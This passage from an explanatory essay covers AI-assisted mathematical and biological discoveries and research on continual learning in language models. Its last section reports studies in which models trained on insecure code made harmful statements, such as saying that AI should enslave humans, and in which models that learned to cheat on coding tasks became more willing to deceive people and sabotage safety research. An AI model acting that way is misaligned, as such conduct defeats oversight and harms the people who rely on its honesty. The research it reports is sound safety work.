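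In October, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that no model produced a new component in short machine learning projects. This doesn't conflict with the discovery of a new code in complexity theory, which a different system produced while working on a different task.

By then, the phrase "merely combining known ideas" had become a joke. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) contrasts AI with most mathematicians, who supposedly have new ideas and write them up well, then admits to kidding. Most human papers also combine known ideas, so a fair test would compare AI proofs with typical human proofs of similar importance, which nobody appears to have done systematically. The two-thirds result would probably do well in such a comparison, since all its ingredients were in print and specialists had not combined them.

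### Building on an AI's idea

Later use by other mathematicians would be stronger evidence of a new concept than a first impression. In one promising case, Alpöge says that he benefited from several of OpenAI's results and names one, the "Siegel argument", which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. His timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a Stepanov-style determinant on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's large release. An argument by one company's AI may therefore have helped him see how to direct another company's AI. But Stepanov's method already existed, and Alpöge's account does not show how much OpenAI's version contributed.

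Most other follow-up work has tried to make the proofs understandable. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, asked Claude for a clearer version of OpenAI's Unique Games proof, and Sernau's team shortened the Riemann proof. McBurnett quotes Tao's argument that mathematicians should now give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting proofs, which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Digesting a proof could reveal a concept that the first version hides, or show that a strange construction was a roundabout version of a known one.

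In one smaller case, people used a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs to improve a bound on cap sets. In another, described in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by a method that no person had thought of and that experts believe may have further uses. So far, no AI-made concept appears to have become the basis of a new area of research. The Unique Games proof was only two months old in early December, so it is too early to count this against the newer ideas.

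### An enzyme without a checker

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a common gene-editing tool. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported in October that the system's function was still unknown. It also reported that Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work a team there had shared with Claude.

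Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Both statements could be true, since two groups searching the same public databases for similar patterns can find the same thing.

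Lean would not settle such a dispute in mathematics either, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not where the idea came from. But mathematicians can accept a theorem while people argue about the credit. No finished proof can establish what the enzyme does. A program can recognise that a stretch of DNA resembles known systems, but biologists have to make the enzyme and test it. This can take many years, as it did with CRISPR. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues described the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, experiments showed in 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012.

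The origin of the idea therefore matters more here. If a prompt specified the enzyme family, the agents may have done a large but fairly routine search, but if they picked it themselves from a vast number of possibilities, they made a judgement that biologists would value. Anthropic could test this by publishing the full prompts and logs, and by rerunning the search with general instructions to see whether the same system ranks near the top.

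### Which part made the discovery

The August logs contain a few clues about what text prediction contributed. The coordinator brought up a theory by Lev Pontryagin and Mark Krein that is almost absent from the files the session had used. E2 named the four authors whose theorem it needed, although it had no internet access. Claude probably learned of the theory and the theorem from published mathematics. It is less clear where Claude learned to abandon a failing brief, run an hour of numerical tests, or look for the opposite of an empty result. People describe such behaviour in writing, and reward training on long tasks might also strengthen it.

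Companies could investigate this by giving the same briefs to versions of a model from before, during and after RL, with the same number of tokens and several runs each. They have not published such a comparison for any of these discoveries. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because a base model may continue the text of a brief instead of carrying it out, and so fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Using imitation learning to teach it to follow briefs would help, but examples from a reward-trained model would pass on some of what that model learned through RL.

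The human contribution also varies. Sumner mostly encouraged the model, though he set the two-thirds target and suggested three early directions that led nowhere. Alpöge brought years of thought about the problem. The result with Alpöge's expert guidance was far greater, but it came three months later, perhaps with a better model and more computing power, so the difference between the results does not measure what Alpöge added.

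Companies also choose which successes to announce. For the zeta result, Anthropic reported hundreds of failed ideas, which gives some sense of the effort behind it. For most of the other proofs, outsiders don't know how many other problems the same system failed to solve, or how much computing each proof took. They can therefore see what the systems achieve at their best, but can't estimate how likely a new attempt is to succeed.

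### Forecasts that failed and forecasts still open

According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The panel's forecast was not unreasonable in itself, since events with a 10% chance do happen, but prediction markets had also given the hypothesis low odds of being solved.

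Wolf's 2025 remark that language models had not created knowledge by connecting unrelated facts now looks clearly wrong about what they can do. Sutton's argument holds up better, because every well-documented success here involved evaluation. The results contradict only the stronger claim that a language model can never judge its own new ideas, and even that evidence is ambiguous because reward training also shaped these models.

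Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who name a new test each time AI passes the last one. This is a fair criticism of anyone who once said that solving a Millennium problem would change their mind. It does not apply to Wolf's main claim, because Wolf wrote in advance that elegant proofs would not count and that the real test was asking new questions. The August session came a little closer to meeting that test because the coordinator, not Sumner, steered the work towards the share of zeros on the line, although number theorists had been studying that question for more than eighty years.

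Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything that people can definitely test. Even if he is right, these successes are weak evidence about research whose standards develop along the way. They also don't test Byrnes's main forecast, which is about models left to develop new fields by themselves for the equivalent of a century. In the August session, sub-agents built on one another's results for two days through files, apparently without any change to the model's weights, but every concept they needed was already in the literature. The Riemann proof took about six weeks by Alpöge's timeline, and an expert chose the direction.

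## Systems built to accumulate what they learn

The Riemann proof drew on more than a century of published mathematics. An AI system that worked alone for years would have to build on its own findings as well. It could store them as text outside the model, use them to update the model's weights, or pass them on to the next model a company trains.

### Notes and long inputs

Most current systems keep what they learn as text. A coding agent loads a file of instructions at the start of each session, searches stored documents, and summarises its work when its input fills up. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares these aids to the diaries of people who cannot form new memories. Some agents learn to manage their own input. With Context-Folding, an agent handles each subtask in a separate branch and keeps only a summary, which can cut its active input to about a tenth of the length.

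Voyager, a 2023 agent by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, shows how a system can build on work it has saved. It played Minecraft using GPT-4 with fixed weights. When it wrote a program that worked, such as one for making a pickaxe, it saved the program in a library for later programs to use. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and its progress tended to level off when the researchers removed the library. But GPT-4's training data included a great deal about Minecraft, so the library mostly held new combinations of concepts already in that data.

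Translating Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is a better test of learning something unfamiliar. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and the model's translations were nearly as good as those of a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a book comes from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. This fits Byrnes's doubt that a model with fixed weights can learn a system of new concepts from text in its input, although newer models may make better use of explanations.

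Google researchers have also built models in which some weights change during use. Titans adds a small memory network to a transformer and stores surprising input by taking a step of gradient descent on that network's weights. Hope, its successor, has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. In one experiment, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of its Manchu after learning Kalamang, but with three update rates it kept nearly all of its Manchu. The largest Hope model trained from scratch has only 1.3 billion weights. Most of the other tests measure whether the model can find or combine facts in a long text, which is easier than developing a new subject.

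### Turning documents into weight changes

A model can also absorb a document by context distillation. The model answers questions with the document in its input, and a copy learns to give the same answers without it:

$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the document, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer and $\theta_c$ the copy's weights. KL measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's. This normally requires a slow training run for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to do it in a single pass. This hypernetwork, which has 309 million weights, reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the model:

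$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

$W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 64,000.

In one test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in a long document. The hypernetwork had trained on documents of at most 256 tokens, but the adapted model could recall the number almost perfectly from documents of 40,000 tokens, five times as many as the original model could read at once. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score that the original model got when it had the passage in its context.

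The copy learns to imitate what the model does when the document is in its input. The model then doesn't have to reread the document, but this training does not teach it to understand more than it did while reading. If Byrnes is right that a model cannot make sense of a linear algebra textbook in its input, an adapter that reproduces the model's answers will also reproduce its errors.

Later systems work with larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes adapters for a model with 284 billion weights. With no document in its input, the adapted model correctly predicted the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than the unadapted model. This measures how well the model can reproduce a text. The next step is to test the adapters on real tasks. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports better question answering than earlier adapter generators achieved,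 but its model still does worse than one with the document in its input.

Adapters for thousands of documents are hard to combine. Joining them takes more memory with each document, and averaging ten unrelated adapters leaves only a tenth of each. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead combine the hypernetwork's internal summaries of the documents and turn the result into one adapter of fixed size. This consistently gave better answers to questions than merging the finished adapters. They trained the system on groups of two to five passages and tested it on groups of up to ten, mostly with questions that needed only one passage. A scientist has to connect far more than ten passages and often needs to notice when two of them conflict.

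### Models that write their own lessons

SEAL, a 2025 system from MIT, lets a model write the text it will learn from. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues describe it in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model reads a passage and writes a lesson, such as a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model trains on the lesson and then answers questions without seeing the passage. The model then learns to write better lessons by imitating those that led to the best answers.

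| What a model with 7 billion weights trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own lessons, before reward | 39.7% |
| The passage and lessons by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own lessons, after reward | 47.0% |

After reward training, the lessons the model wrote for itself helped it about as much as lessons written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. It learned from reward which explanations work for it in particular, something human text hardly covers. But SEAL needs questions with known answers to score the lessons, and a researcher who has just found something new has no such questions.

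SEAL also had trouble accumulating knowledge. As the model absorbed one passage after another, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones. TTT-Discover avoids this by training a model on a single open problem, but that training doesn't help with the next problem.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Neural networks forget because different tasks share the same weights. Take a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it makes an error of $\delta_B$ on example B and corrects its weights with a step of size $\alpha$, its answer to an older example A changes by

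$$\Delta \hat y_A = \alpha\,\delta_B\,(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

The last factor measures how much the inputs overlap. If A is (1, 1, 0), B is (0, 1, 1), the error on B is 2 and the step size is 0.1, correcting B moves the answer to A by 0.2, even though that answer needed no correction. After thousands of such corrections, the model may be unable to do the old task at all, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

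The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with new ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that wider networks also help, because their corrections for different tasks overlap less. Language models go through several very different kinds of training one after another, which would not work if each erased what the model learned in the last. The essay also notes that old knowledge often survives in a network that seems to have forgotten it, and that retraining the final layer can recover it.

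A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. A standard network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a model with no hidden layers. Common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduce the loss of plasticity. Some researchers think the abrupt changes between tasks exaggerate it.

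Even a network that forgets nothing and can still learn new things may not learn cumulatively. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may also improve her understanding of the earlier ones. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, language models are weakest at this cumulative learning. They can often learn a task from their input, but there is no general method for using what they learned in later work.

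### Training each model on its predecessors' work

Companies can avoid most forgetting by training a new model on old and new material together. DeepSeek did this with its R1 model, whose training steps it published in 2025. It trained an early version by RL, had that version write many solutions, and kept those that passed its checks. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 of other kinds. It then went back to the base model, trained it to imitate all 800,000, and applied RL again.

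These systems find solutions through reinforcement learning and pass them to later models through imitation learning. Checking the solutions first matters because a model that learns from all of its predecessor's output also learns its errors. If 5% of a system's findings are false and a new result depends on 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are true is about 36%. In mathematics, a proof checker removes nearly all of this risk, but biologists cannot check results as easily.

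Retraining can also happen quickly. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has updated its model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, accepts that this is continual learning but thinks it is inefficient because it needs data from a great many people. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with what everyone else is teaching it.

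Human science also accumulates across generations, as students learn from the publications of people who have died. A series of models could do the same even if each model's weights stayed fixed during use. Byrnes predicts that a closed group of language models could not invent useful concepts and train their successors on them. DeepSeek's examples do not test this prediction, because people had written most of the problems and already knew the answers. There appears to be no published experiment in which several generations of models develop a subject without new human text.

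### Sutton's two remedies

Sutton wants a single agent that never stops learning. He told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and proposed giving every weight its own step size. In the example above, A and B share only the second weight. If that weight's step size is 0.001 while the third weight's stays at 0.1, the answer to A changes by only 0.002, and the model can still learn B through the third weight.

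The algorithm has to find suitable step sizes by itself. Sutton's 1992 method, IDBD, does this for simple models. *Learning to Forget* (2026) gives its central update:

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the step size for weight $i$, $\delta$ is the current error, $x_i$ is the input, and $h_i$ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. The constant $\theta$ sets how fast step sizes change. If the new correction points the same way as recent ones, the weight probably needs to move further, so its step size grows. If the corrections keep reversing, the step size shrinks.

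This rule does not identify which old skills matter. If a new task keeps pushing a shared weight in one direction, the step size grows and the old skill disappears faster. The method must be trained on tasks that come and go before it can learn which weights to leave alone. Javed says developers could not simply apply such algorithms to an existing language model, and would have to train a new one from scratch so that it learned how to learn along the way.

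Continual backpropagation, from the *Nature* paper, deals with plasticity. Sutton argues that ordinary training gradually uses up the variety in a network's random starting weights. The new method keeps a score for each unit in the network:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|a_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activity, $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights, and $\eta$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes the score change slowly. A unit that is rarely active or has small outgoing weights scores low. From time to time, the algorithm replaces a few of the lowest-scoring units with new random ones. Their outgoing weights start at zero so that adding them doesn't change the network's output, and they get some time to become useful before the algorithm can replace them. In the image experiment, networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well.

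These apply Campbell's variation and selection inside a network, where random units provide the variation and training tests them. The image experiment measured how well a network learned each new task, not how much it remembered of the old ones, so it is good evidence about plasticity but does not show that Sutton has solved the problem of forgetting.

### An agent that sets its own subproblems

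Sutton's larger design is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. *The Oak Architecture* describes an RL agent in which every part learns continually, every weight has its own step size, and the agent keeps creating abstractions. Each abstraction begins with a feature, something the agent can recognise, such as an open door. The agent sets itself the subproblem of making the feature occur and learns an option for solving it, which is a way of acting and a rule for when to stop. It then learns a model of what the option leads to and uses it to plan.

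The subproblem must not distract the agent from its main goal. In a 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues proposed subproblems that respect the main reward. In simplified form, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\tau} R_k + V(S_\tau) + b\,f(S_\tau)\right]$$

Here $R_k$ is the ordinary reward at step $k$, $\tau$ is the step at which the option stops, $V$ estimates the reward still to come, and $b$ is a bonus for reaching the feature $f$. The agent learns to open the door, but not if this means falling down the stairs. Once it has the option, it can treat opening the door as a single step in a plan. If each option takes 100 basic actions, a plan of ten options covers 1,000 actions. The agent can also build new features from what it has learned, so later abstractions could in principle build on earlier ones.

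OaK partly meets Wolf's demand for systems that ask their own questions, since the agent sets its own subproblems. But someone still sets the main reward, and it is unclear what reward would lead an agent to something like group theory. Javed thinks a system would recognise a better paradigm through experience, perhaps because the new paradigm makes better predictions. That would suit physics better than pure mathematics, where a concept's value may become clear only through later theorems.

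DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves in Go, chess and Atari games without being told the rules, and planned with those predictions. It is a counterexample to Sutton's claim in the Sequoia interview that nobody in the field has yet had a system learn a model of its world and then plan with it, though he admits there may be exceptions. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered itself, is more accurate. MuZero is consistent with that claim because it looks ahead one move at a time.

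### What Oak Lab has shown

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

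Javed told Sequoia Capital that running an agent with a trillion weights on 20 watts is impossible with current technology, because just keeping the weights in memory would probably take more power than that. Sutton expects hardware to become about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so an equivalent agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today.

So far Oak Lab has published plans and some early work on algorithms. Its first research post tests one component of the design by comparing IDBD and a version for neural networks, NetworkIDBD, with ordinary gradient descent. The lab does not appear to have shown an agent that builds abstractions over a long period, or one that makes a discovery. Javed expects the new approach to do worse than current systems before it does better. That is reasonable for a lab a few months old, but it means early results will provide little evidence about whether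 he and Sutton are right.

### Agents that extend their own work

Programming tasks can test whether agents can build on their earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 coding agents 36 problems whose requirements grew in stages. At each of 196 checkpoints, an agent had to extend its own earlier program. The best agent passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no agent solved any problem from start to finish.

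The programs also got worse as they grew. The agents added redundant code and piled more complexity into a few places. Their code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source projects by people, and it scored twice as high on a measure of concentrated complexity. The human projects also deteriorated over time, but less often and by less. A poor early decision does little harm in a test with one task, but it makes every later stage harder when an agent has to extend its own program.

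These results date from March 2026, and the agents have improved a great deal since. The Riemann proof was a much longer project, and it succeeded. But it was also somewhat bloated, as shown by the far shorter version that followed within days. Lean ensured that the long version was correct. In a project without such a checker, bloat would make mistakes harder to find, and later researchers would have trouble extracting a concept to build on.

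Results from tests of whole research projects are also less favourable than those in mathematics. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that early evidence from a test called InnovationEval suggests AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

People and models working together already accumulate knowledge, and this may be speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

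This is compatible with Owen's finding, because a tool can double a laboratory's speed even if the laboratory would achieve little without its staff. Anthropic's researchers choose projects, notice when a result looks wrong and remember what failed last year. The models write code and run experiments, and some of what the company learns goes into training the next model. The organisation as a whole therefore learns continually, even if each model's weights stay fixed while it is in use.

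The assessment cannot show how much imitation and reward each contributed to those models, and "well-specified tasks" excludes research whose questions develop during the work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### Whether good behaviour would last

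Byrnes thinks continual learning matters for safety. Language models behave fairly decently, and he thinks this comes largely from imitating people, who mostly write as though honesty and kindness matter. A model that kept learning for years would change its weights to serve some other objective, such as solving problems. Byrnes doubts that the decent behaviour would survive, because nothing in that objective would maintain it. If each of 10,000 updates weakened a habit by 0.01%, only about 37% of it would remain. The updates would also discourage honesty directly wherever it got in the way of success.

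Some experiments support this worry. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a model learned through RL to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

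Both groups also found that the damage depended on how training presented the bad behaviour. Betley's model stayed well behaved when the users in its training examples asked for insecure code for a class. MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Researchers at OpenAI reported that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the kind of change Betley found. Developers might therefore maintain good behaviour by training on it regularly, much as they mix in old examples to prevent forgetting.

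Current models are also some evidence against rapid decay, because they go through a lot of RL and most of their behaviour remains acceptable. But their developers alternate RL with training on good behaviour, test the result, and then freeze the weights. A model that changes every day is no longer the model that was tested last month, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that much alignment research assumes frozen weights.

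People usually stay decent through decades of learning, which suggests that open-ended learning need not destroy decency. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, such as caring what others think of them, which act as part of people's reward throughout life. An AI system would need something equivalent, and nobody knows how to specify it. Wyeth proposes training a model to update itself as a person would. This might carry over human values along with human learning, but it requires the learning algorithm that he and Byrnes agree is missing.

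Developers could also penalise drift to keep the model close to its original, well-behaved version. A strong penalty could stop the model from learning new concepts, which is the purpose of continual learning. A weak one would let the model learn them but would also let its behaviour drift.
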